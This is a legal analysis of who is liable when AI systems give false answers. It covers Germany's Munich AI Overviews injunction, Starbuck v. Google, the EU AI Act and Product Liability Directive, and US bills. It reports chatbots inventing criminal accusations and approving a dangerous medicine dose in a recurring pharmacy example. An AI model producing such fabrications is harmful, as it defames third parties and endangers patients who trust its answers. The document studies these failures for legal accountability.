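Sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, another German court considered whether readers should check AI output for themselves. Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Two linked publishing companies found that a search for their online shop's name and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began by confirming the suspicion. According to the overview, the companies trapped customers in subscriptions, demanded money they had already received, and changed names to avoid detection. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the search.

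The overview cited as its main source a law firm's article, which was about a different company and didn't mention the publishers. Anyone who clicked the link and read carefully could have discovered this.

On 28 May 2026, the Munich I Regional Court granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted (LG München I, case 26 O 869/26). German law distinguishes between someone who directly interferes with another person's rights and someone who only contributes to the interference. Search engines have usually belonged to the second group, so they had to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The court put Google in the first group because the overview organised the material in its own way and made claims that none of the linked pages contained, rather than just listing other people's pages. Someone who directly interferes can face an injunction without being at fault, so Google's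 care in building the system was no defence.

Google argued that sensible users could see that the overview came from other websites, could follow the links, and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court gave three answers. First, the overview went beyond its sources, so Google couldn't attribute everything in it to them. Second, someone who makes a statement isn't normally excused just because readers could disprove it with further research. German courts had already held this in cases about newspaper readers who look only at the front page. Third, if users had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

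The court also noted that nothing in the overview indicated it might be unreliable. Google had put an explanation in a menu that readers had to open by clicking three dots. The judges therefore didn't have to decide whether a clear warning at the top would have helped. Such a warning might have changed how readers understood the overview, but the court's other reasons would still have counted against Google.

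In an American case, Google argued the opposite about its readers. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), the company told a federal judge in Illinois in January that AI Overviews couldn't have defamed a man, because the disclaimers meant ordinary users wouldn't believe the summaries conveyed facts.

For an affected third party, the strongest argument in the Munich judgment is that the publishers had no claim against the websites, because the websites hadn't made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim of a plausible falsehood might therefore have no claim against anyone. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists this as one of the judgment's three main arguments, alongside the overview's own wording and its unsourced claims.

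The publishers had also complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February, before going to court. Google answered that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they completed. They said that a search on 10 February still produced much the same text. The court decided that Google would have lost even if it only had to check an overview after a complaint, because it could have compared the overview with its sources and didn't.

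The judgment is a preliminary injunction that bars Google from repeating the accusations, with fines of up to €250,000 for a breach. It does not award damages. At the end of August, the copy of the LG München I judgment in Bavaria's legal database listed no appeal court, though this doesn't rule out a pending appeal.

Commentators disagree about how settled German law is. Giovanni Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees courts converging, citing a September 2025 Hamburg ruling that applied personality rights to a statement a chatbot had invented and a Frankfurt ruling that competition law could in principle cover AI overviews. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) discusses the Munich judgment alongside one from Berlin a few days later and describes an emerging debate. Grünecker's more cautious view seems right while an appeal in the Hamm case remains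 possible, since a single decision by the Federal Court of Justice could change how all these courts rule.

### Starbuck v. Google

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has brought a stronger case than Walters did, though no court has yet decided whether he is right. His complaint lists 22 answers from Google's AI between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including accusations of rape, a conviction for assault and a guilty plea over a shooting. He says all of them are invented, and Google hasn't claimed that any are true.

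On 24 July, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage a Delaware judge has to accept the complaint's factual claims and ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so the ruling establishes very little about what Google did. Google also accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge didn't have to decide that question.

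Google argued that its accuracy warnings defeated the claim because no reasonable person who saw them would rely on the answers, and because a company that warns people isn't acting with malice. The same arguments helped OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Adams postponed ruling on both because she had no evidence of what the warnings contained, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. Google asked her to take judicial notice of their wording, but she declined.

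She added that the Walters ruling might not help Google even later in the case. The Georgia court had evidence of what one reader believed. In Delaware, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. Starbuck also alleges that Google built its AI to harm him, and Google cited no case on whether a warning protects a company that intends its product to make false statements.

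That allegation rests mainly on the chatbot's own "confession", which is poor evidence. Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917 people who received falsehoods about him also came from the chatbot. Chatbots usually can't access records of other people's conversations, so the number may well be another hallucination. Adams accepted it as possible for now but noted that Starbuck may find it hard to prove who received the statements.

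If the accusations did reach about 2.8 million readers, the warnings would look much less effective than they did for Riehl. A warning that stopped 99% of those readers from believing the accusations would still leave about 28,000 who believed them. A court that asks only what a reasonable reader would think does not have to count those people, even though Starbuck would have to live with what they believe about him.

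Starbuck's complaints to Google may matter more than the company's warnings to users. He says he told the company about false statements on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and that its legal department received his letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 answers came after the letters. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would be false. Starbuck, however, might be able to prove that people responsible for Google's AI knew about these accusations and left them uncorrected. The letters' contents aren't yet in evidence, and they may be too vague to prove this.

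Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta and later dropped it. So his lawsuits haven't yet produced a ruling on the warnings themselves.

### Does it matter who read the warning?

The table compares these cases with the simple explanation that a warning defeats claims by users who read it but is less effective against claims by third parties who didn't.

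| Case | Who sued | Who had seen a warning | Result | Fit with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Walters** | Third party | The only reader | Provider won | Poor: the reader's warning helped defeat a third party |
| **Hangzhou** | User | The user | Provider won | Good, though he also had no loss |
| **Moffatt** | User | No accuracy warning at issue | User won | Doesn't test it |
| **Hamm** | Consumer association | No displayed warning at issue | Association won | Doesn't test it |
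| **Munich** | Third parties | Only readers who opened a menu | Publishers won an injunction | Fairly good, but no prominent warning |
| **Nanjing** | Third party | Unclear | Third party won | Result fits, reason unclear |
| **Starbuck** | Third party | For the court to establish | Undecided | Undecided |

Only the Hangzhou case clearly supports the first half of the explanation, and none of the cases proves the second half. Proving it would require a case in which a third party won against a company that had prominently warned every reader.

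What the claimant has to prove explains the results better. A false accusation harms someone's reputation only through its readers, so if a warning stops them from taking the accusation seriously, the victim has lost little, even if he never saw the warning. That is why Riehl's knowledge could defeat Walters' claim. In a case about carelessness, such as the one in Hangzhou, a warning is evidence that the company took care, and the court can weigh it against the company's other conduct. In Munich the publishers didn't have to prove carelessness to get an injunction, so evidence of care mattered much less.

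The outcome seems to depend more on the country than on the date. Cai's article is introduced with the claim that courts are increasingly holding AI providers responsible for managing hallucinations, but providers won two of its four cases, Walters and Hangzhou. The dates don't clearly show courts becoming stricter. Both wins came in 2025, the same year as the Hamburg ruling against a chatbot's fabricated claim, and a Canadian tribunal had already ruled against Air Canada in 2024.

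None of these cases involved a physical injury, so they are an uncertain guide to what the father could recover. His injury also depended on a reader's belief, since he took the tablets because his daughter trusted the chatbot. But the warning did not make her doubt the answer, so it did not prevent his injury, which his hospital records document. The pharmacy chain could still argue that displaying the warning was reasonable care, or that the daughter was to blame for ignoring it. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that some jurors would be open to blaming her.

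The Hangzhou court's approach would probably help him most on the question of care, because the court described higher standards for healthcare. The Hamm court's approach would also help, because people obviously ask pharmacies about doses, and a filter for dose questions is about as easy to add as one for the word "specialist". However, that case was about an order to stop misleading consumers, so a claim for compensation would need its own legal basis.

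Complaints could also change the outcome for later victims. If another customer had reported the same wrong dose in May and the chain had done nothing, a general notice about mistakes would be a weak defence to the father's claim in July, because the chain would have known about a specific danger and told nobody. The first victim can't use this argument, and later victims can use it only if somebody notices the error and complains to a company that can correct it.

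### When the provider and the builder are different companies

None of these rulings divides liability between a model provider and a separate application builder. OpenAI, Google and the Hangzhou company all ran products on their own models. Air Canada and Aesthetify were each the only defendant in their case, and neither case examined the role of whoever trained the underlying model.

The Hamm case is the most relevant because another company, Curia Consulting, had built the chatbot for the clinic, Aesthetify. The consumer association didn't sue Curia, and the court held that Aesthetify was responsible for Curia's work under German competition law. An application builder therefore can't defend itself against such a claim by blaming its supplier. But the judgment doesn't settle whether Aesthetify could recover its costs from Curia, or whether either could recover anything from a model provider.

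The German courts' reasoning about control could apply to both companies in a supply chain. In Hamm, the clinic had enough control because it could change the chatbot's instructions and filter its answers. In Munich, the court stressed that only Google could influence the algorithms behind its overviews. A pharmacy chain has the same kind of control as the clinic, and its model provider has some of the control that Google had. Vetrugno reads the Munich ruling as covering any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. That would include the pharmacy, but perhaps not the provider, whose name the pharmacy's customers never see. Nobody has shown that a German court would treat a provider that only rents out its model as the author of the answers on another company's website.

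Victims also have practical reasons to sue only one company. The father knows the pharmacy's name but may never learn whose model it used. If he wins, the pharmacy chain can ask the model provider to contribute, but the liability cap in their contract may leave the chain paying most of the loss. Many such disputes between companies will probably settle or never start, so courts may get few chances to divide the loss.

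A court that did get the chance would need evidence that the Hamm judges didn't need. Aesthetify argued that nobody could tell whether the false answers came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination. The judges didn't have to find out, because the clinic was responsible whatever the cause. To divide the cost of the father's treatment fairly, a court would have to know whether the model confused the two dose limits, whether the search step missed the leaflet, and who could have discovered either problem. It would depend on logs that the chain may not have kept and test results that the provider may never have published.

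## How European Union law divides the duties

Unlike those court rulings, European Union legislation gives model providers and application builders separate duties. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets out what each must do before anyone comes to harm. The new Product Liability Directive, which takes effect on 9 December 2026, determines who must compensate people injured by defective products.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which simplified some duties and postponed others. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the changes appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text.

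### The Act's names for the companies

The Act uses the word "provider" for two kinds of business. The first trains a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the EU market. The second develops an AI system, such as a chatbot, or pays someone to develop it, and puts it into service under its own name. If that system contains a model, the Act also calls the business a "downstream provider". A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

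| Role | Term in the AI Act | In the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| **Model provider** | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | The company that rents out the model |
| **Application builder** | Downstream provider, and often deployer too | The pharmacy chain |
| **User** | No special term; private users aren't deployers | The daughter |
| **Affected third party** | "Affected person", which the Act doesn't define | The father |

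The pharmacy chain is a provider as well as a deployer, because it assembled the chatbot and put it on its website under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the similar example of an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house for its own use. If the chain had bought a finished chatbot and used it unchanged under the supplier's name, the supplier would be the provider and the chain only a deployer. The chain would become a provider if it retrained that chatbot and relaunched it under its own name. It is less clear whether adding a few instructions would be enough.

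### What a model provider must tell a builder

Article 53(1)(b) requires model providers to give information to companies that intend to build on their models. The information must give builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, though providers may protect their trade secrets. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2025. For models released before that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

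Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is intended to perform, the usage policy, the release date, the number of parameters, the licence, the maximum length of inputs and outputs, and the data used for training and testing. The list doesn't include error rates or known failures, so a pharmacy chain could receive every item and still not know how often the model approves a dangerous dose.

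Article 53(1)(a) does require providers to document a model's testing "and the results of its evaluation", but this documentation is for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, which can ask to see it. The chain could argue that nobody can have a good understanding of a model's limitations without such results. That seems a fair reading of the Act, but a provider could reply that it has supplied everything on the list.

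The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, gives providers a standard way to comply. Its Model Documentation Form marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or builders. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter also promise to give builders, on request, further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. The pharmacy chain may find this promise more useful than the form, because it can ask specifically about doses. But a provider that has never tested its model on doses can truthfully answer that it doesn't know. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

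Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the parameters and certain other information, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". A company that downloads a small open-weight model may therefore have all the parameters but no right to an explanation of the model's weaknesses.

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also assess large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These include malfunctions that directly or indirectly cause serious harm to someone's health, so the father's stay in hospital might count. But the provider can report it only if somebody tells them, and the Act doesn't require the builder of an ordinary chatbot to do so.

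### When fine-tuning makes a builder a model provider

A builder that modifies a model enough becomes the provider of a new model and has to document its changes. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set the threshold for computing power used in the modification at a third of that used to train the original.

Few builders will reach that threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and the pharmacy chain fine-tunes it on 20,000 dose answers of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the chain uses less than a millionth of what the developer used. Yet 20,000 badly chosen answers could make the model much worse at answering questions about doses. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a change affects accuracy.

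The chain is still responsible for the finished chatbot as its provider. The extent of the chain's duties depends mainly on whether the chatbot is "high-risk".

### High-risk systems

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups, such as elderly patients. The people who oversee the system must be able to override it, and the companies involved must keep its logs for at least six months. The pharmacy chain would have most of what it needs if its supplier had to meet all these requirements.

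The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they fall into one of two groups, so a chatbot isn't high-risk just because a wrong answer could put someone in hospital. The first group is defined by a list of uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, which doesn't include ordinary pharmacy advice. The second consists of products that need an outside assessment under existing EU safety laws, and AI systems that serve as safety components in them. One of these laws governs medical devices, including software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. It generally requires an outside assessment if the software informs decisions about treatment. A chatbot promoted as working out how much of a drug a particular patient can take might well be a medical device, but one that only repeats the leaflet probably isn't.

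The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, marketing and documentation, so the way the chain describes its chatbot affects whether it counts as high-risk. A notice that "this chatbot does not give medical advice" might help to keep the chatbot out of that category without changing any of its answers. The notice would be less convincing beside a button labelled "Ask about your dose".

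Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If a pharmacy chain buys a general customer-service chatbot and turns it into a dosing adviser that counts as a medical device, the chain becomes the provider of the high-risk system, and the original supplier has to help it comply. The 2026 amendment specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing. A supplier that knew its chatbot confused single-dose and daily limits would therefore have to tell the chain.

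However, the supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms could be enough, so the Act lets a supplier use a warning to pass responsibility to its customers. OpenAI states in its service terms that its services aren't intended for diagnosis or treatment, though a court might not find this clear enough.

Another part of Article 25 applies when a company supplies only a model or another component. The supplier and the provider of the high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This rule doesn't include the same exemption for suppliers. A pharmacy chain could use it to ask for more than the standard terms, although a supplier might prefer to turn down the business.

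None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for medical devices and other regulated products, to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. A chain could launch a dosing adviser in 2027, leave its design unchanged and stay outside the AI Act's accuracy rules for years, although the rules on medical devices already apply.

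### Does an ordinary chatbot have to be accurate?

The AI Act doesn't impose a general duty of factual accuracy on ordinary chatbots. The accuracy requirements in Article 15 cover only high-risk systems. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, but nobody designed the pharmacy's chatbot to mislead the daughter. Article 4 originally required companies to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, not their customers. Since the 2026 amendment, companies need only support staff literacy.

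A pharmacy chain could therefore comply with every part of the Act that applies to it while its chatbot kept approving taking four tablets at once.

This omission is partly defensible, because a general duty to be truthful would be hard to define for chatbots that also write fiction. The Act also leaves consumer protection and product safety law in place, and consumer law led three companies to promise clearer warnings in Italy. EU data protection law separately requires companies to keep personal data accurate, which may help someone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime.

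### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Article 50 does apply to ordinary chatbots, but it is about whether people know that AI produced something, not whether it is true.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| **Tell people they are interacting with AI** | Provider of the system | 2 August 2026 |
| **Mark output so that software can detect it as AI-generated** | Provider of the system | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
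| **Label deepfakes and some published text** | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

In the pharmacy case, the chain has all of these duties. The company that supplies the model has none unless it also offers its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. According to PPC Land (2026), the penalty for breaking these rules is up to 3% of turnover.

Under the Commission's guidelines, one prominent notice before the conversation starts is usually enough, but the Commission expects that health advice will probably need periodic reminders. A company can't just mention AI in its terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant", or state somewhere that "services on this website use AI". Notices must also suit elderly people and children if either group is likely to use the chatbot. The chain couldn't leave the notice out by arguing that customers obviously know they are talking to a machine, because the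 Commission rules out that exception for chatbots open to the general public, including vulnerable people.

The Commission says the notice should help people adjust their trust in AI and avoid relying on it too much. But the daughter already knew she was using a chatbot, and the banner experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives little reason to expect such a notice to help much.

Two of the safer designs for a pharmacy don't need the notice. A web form that applies fixed dose limits isn't an AI system under the Act, and the chain doesn't have to give notice of an AI-written answer if a pharmacist properly reviews it and sends it to the customer personally. This gives the chain a small incentive to use these designs, but adding a notice is so easy that the incentive probably won't influence the decision.

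### Marking and labelling

The marking duty requires provenance marks that software can read, such as a hidden watermark or information attached to a file. The provider of the system must also make available a way to detect the marks. A pharmacy chain probably can't design a watermark for text, so the Commission allows it to rely on one from its model provider. The chain must still show that the watermark meets the Act's requirements. The Commission encourages model providers to build marking into their models, but the Act doesn't require them to.

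Marks can't distinguish good advice from bad, because the correct dose and the wrong one would carry the same mark. They are also lost when someone passes on advice by phone, so they wouldn't have helped the father if his daughter had phoned him with the advice. Marking is better suited to countering deliberate deception, but the seller of herbal painkillers can build a system from an open-weight model and leave the marks out. The seller would be breaking the law, but Article 50 doesn't apply to the company that released the bare model.

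The labelling duty covers text that a business publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest, which include public health and consumer safety. The pharmacy chatbot's answers don't need this label, because each goes to only one customer. An AI-written article about painkillers on the chain's website probably needs the label. The seller's fake testimonials probably do too, because the Commission exempts advertising text only if it makes no claims about things like health. But a seller who wants people to believe that pharmacists wrote the testimonials is unlikely to label them.

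A business doesn't have to label the text if a person has reviewed it, or an editor has controlled it, and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The guidelines make this exception fairly demanding:

- The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, which includes checking the facts.
- A spell-check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough.
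- If AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies.
- The business should publish the name and contact details of whoever is responsible.

The chain can therefore either label its painkiller article or have a pharmacist fact-check it. The fact-check would catch more errors, but the label costs less and satisfies Article 50 even if the article contains a dangerous dose.

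Companies can show they comply with the marking and labelling rules by following a second voluntary code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged this code adequate for the purpose.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted, but doesn't give a separate adoption date.

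### Who pays under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act doesn't give the father a right to compensation, but the new Product Liability Directive might. It replaces a 1985 directive and broadens the definition of a product to include software, as Wolf Theiss explains in its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). This includes software used over the internet, so a chatbot on a website can qualify. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. The father wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, as he would under the Hangzhou court's approach.

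The pharmacy chain would count as the manufacturer because it developed the chatbot and offers it under its own name. The model provider would probably count as the manufacturer of a component, since the chatbot can't work without the model. A component maker is liable if its component is defective and made the whole product defective, but it has a defence if the problem came from the design of the finished product. The model provider could therefore argue that the defect was in the pharmacy's search step, which missed the leaflet. That argument would be weaker if the model also confused the two limits when given the leaflet.

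If both companies are liable, their liability is joint and several, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, so the father can collect the full amount from either one. The companies can't reduce what they owe him by arguing that his daughter, a third party, should have checked the answer. They could argue for a reduction if he was careless himself, perhaps by ignoring the instructions on the packet.

Under the directive, no contract can exclude or limit liability to the injured person. But the directive may not protect the chain from the liability cap and the indemnity in its contract with the provider. If the father collects from the chain, the cap may leave the chain with most of the loss. If he collects from the provider, the indemnity may let the provider recover the money from the chain.

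### Warnings and evidence

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, including any warnings, and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The standard is what the public at large can expect rather than what one well-informed reader knew, so the reasoning that helped OpenAI against Walters is harder to apply under the directive. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" would probably not defeat the father's claim. A model provider's statement that its model isn't for medical use might help the provider more, but it would help less if the provider had promoted the model for health questions.

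The father would also find it easier to get evidence. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* lists access to evidence among the new procedures, along with rebuttable presumptions that a product was defective or caused the damage. If he presents a plausible claim, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If a company doesn't comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The provider and the chain therefore have a reason to keep good test records, which they may need to rebut a presumption.

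### A wrong dose and a false accusation

The hardest question for the father is whether a wrong answer is a defect in the software or merely bad information. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice ruled on a claim against the publisher of an Austrian newspaper. A health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the bad advice was unrelated to the physical newspaper. The recitals to the new directive also state that information isn't a product.

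The pharmacy chain would probably rely on that case, but the newspaper only printed an error that a person had made, while the chatbot's software produced the error itself. Answering questions is also the chatbot's main function, so a chatbot that approves dangerous doses seems defective in the ordinary sense. The father probably has the better argument, though it would be weaker if the chatbot had accurately repeated a mistake on the chain's product page.

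The directive mostly doesn't cover the kind of harm that false accusations cause. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for their work. It doesn't cover damage to someone's reputation or purely financial losses, such as the extra money Jake Moffatt paid for his flight. The law blog Inside Privacy notes that the directive does cover psychological harm. The harm has to be a medically recognised condition, so someone who became clinically depressed after a chatbot accused them of a crime might have a claim for the illness, but not for the accusation itself. Only people can claim, which rules out businesses such as the publishers in the Munich case.

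The Commission had proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to bring claims based on fault, including for kinds of harm that product liability doesn't cover. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. People falsely accused by a chatbot therefore still depend mainly on data protection law and on laws about reputation, which vary by country.

### Which countries are ready

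Each EU country must write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken only first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

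The new rules cover products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text. A chatbot that a pharmacy launched in November would normally fall under the old rules, although a major update might bring it under the new ones.

National laws may also differ in ways that affect claims. The directive gives manufacturers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries can depart from this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it. The defence shouldn't help much with paracetamol, since Kousar and colleagues found the problem just by questioning the models. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could help claimants benefit from the presumptions about defects, but that wording may conflict with the directive.

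In a country that misses the deadline, the father generally couldn't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. If that wasn't enough, he might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, and taxpayers would then pay for the error made by the pharmacy's chatbot.

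## Statutes and bills in the United States and Asia

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act or its Product Liability Directive. Members of Congress have proposed very different ways to divide responsibility for AI's mistakes, and California and Colorado have passed laws. China and South Korea regulate AI companies nationally. Most of these measures aren't mainly about false answers.

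| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Subject | Effect on responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RISE Act (US)** | Senate bill, still in committee in June | False output used by professionals | Developers escape liability if they document a model's limits |
| **AI LEAD Act (US)** | Senate bill, still in committee in June | AI harm in general | Developers are liable and can't sign it away |
| **SAFE AI Act (US)** | Discussion draft | AI harm in general | Developers are liable for some harm to third parties |
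| **AI Transparency Act (California)** | In force, amended 30 September | Deceptive images, video and audio | Providers must act against customers they know have disabled provenance marking |
| **AB 316 (California)** | In force since 1 January | AI harm in general | Nobody can blame the AI itself |
| **SB 26-189 (Colorado)** | Due on 1 January 2027, but facing a lawsuit | Automated decisions about people | Developers inform, deployers explain, and both answer for discrimination |
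| **Generative AI measures (China)** | In force since August 2023 | Unlawful content, including some false information | Whoever offers the service to the public answers for its content |
| **AI Basic Act (South Korea)** | In force since 22 January | AI harm in general, and disclosure of AI use | Separate roles for developers and businesses that use their AI |

One of the two Senate bills would let a provider pass on responsibility by disclosing a model's limits, while the other would largely stop it from doing so. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

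### Immunity in exchange for documentation

The *RISE Act of 2025*, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate that June, would make AI developers immune from civil liability for "errors" when a licensed professional uses their product to serve a client. Errors include false, misleading or fabricated output. A year later, PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed the bill as being in the Senate Commerce Committee.

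To qualify, a developer would have to publish three things:

- a model card that includes test methods, performance figures, intended uses and limitations
- the model's specification, including any hidden standing instructions and the guidance given to human raters
- clear documentation for professionals about known limitations, ways the product fails and suitable uses.

This goes well beyond the AI Act's minimum list for builders. The bill also treats any company that sells an AI product under its own name as a developer, so a software supplier that told its chatbot to "be reassuring and avoid unnecessary referrals" would have to publish that instruction to get immunity.

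But the model card only has to be as rigorous as those of "industry peers", and the average score in the 2025 transparency index was low. The developer also only has to describe the limitations it knows about, so one that never tested its model on doses could qualify without mentioning them.

If the provider later discovered the problem, it would have 30 days to update its documents. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity only for harm that the missing update caused after the deadline. Immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, so a provider that knew of a serious danger and didn't disclose it might still be liable.

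Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) presents the bill as a way to keep professionals responsible for checking AI output and for the advice they give. This makes some sense, since a pharmacist who is told that a model confuses two limits would know what to look for, and the daughter wouldn't. But professionals don't always catch mistakes, as the experiment with physicians and citations showed.

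The bill wouldn't affect the father's claim, because his daughter isn't a pharmacist. But if the chain had a pharmacist review each chatbot answer for safety, and the pharmacist missed the error, the provider could be immune. The father would then have to claim from the pharmacist or the chain. The provider would have good reason to encourage human review but less reason to retrain the model, much like the provider with no liability in the earlier worked example.

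### Liability that a contract can't remove

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) three months after the RISE Act. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. A developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken all possible care. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and BillTrack50 showed no further progress by June 2026.

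In a claim about careless design, the father would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The study by Kousar and colleagues might help him, because some models approved far fewer prohibited doses than others.

The bill would require warnings to give users enough information about foreseeable risks and safe use. "AI can make mistakes" probably wouldn't meet that standard for a chatbot that discusses doses. A developer could argue that it needn't warn people about an "open and obvious" risk. Most Americans know that AI makes mistakes, but few would know that a particular model confuses single-dose and daily limits.

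The bill covers more kinds of harm than the EU's directive, including financial loss and damage to reputation. It might therefore help people whom a chatbot falsely accuses of crimes. However, its findings describe product liability rules that don't affect "expressive speech", which a court might read as a reason not to apply the bill to defamation.

Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the product, or deliberately misused it and caused harm. A modification is substantial only if it changes the product's purpose, design or use in a way the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have expected. Adding a pharmacy chain's product pages to a general-purpose model probably wouldn't qualify. But the bill also counts anyone who designs an AI system as a developer, so the chain may be one anyway because it designed its chatbot. The bill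 works best when one company makes a finished product and another uses it, but most chatbots aren't built that way.

A provider that wrote "not for medical advice" in its terms could still argue that the pharmacy had misused the model. That argument would be weaker if the provider had promoted the model for health uses. The provider would also remain liable for defects that made foreseeable misuse unreasonably dangerous, unless a substantial modification alone caused the harm.

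The bill would also bar a developer from "unreasonably" limiting its liability in an agreement with a deployer, and courts couldn't enforce a clause that did. If a wrong dose caused a $400,000 loss, a clause capping the provider's share at $10,000 would clearly be open to challenge. The bill doesn't expressly ban clauses that make the builder indemnify the provider, so a court would have to decide whether those also limit liability unreasonably. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the ban extends to agreements with consumers, such as the terms of use on the chain's website.

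If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the reach of US courts, the deployer would have to pay in its place and could then try to recover the money. A deployer that downloaded a free model from an untraceable developer would therefore take on that developer's liability. If the developer was in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the deployer from the case unless the deployer's own conduct made it liable.

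When both companies were at fault, each would be "jointly and severally liable" for only the portion of the harm it caused, although the phrase normally means that a victim can collect everything from either company. If a court blamed the provider for 60% of the $400,000 and the chain for 40%, the father could apparently collect $240,000 from the provider and $160,000 from the chain. If the chain went bankrupt, he could lose the $160,000.

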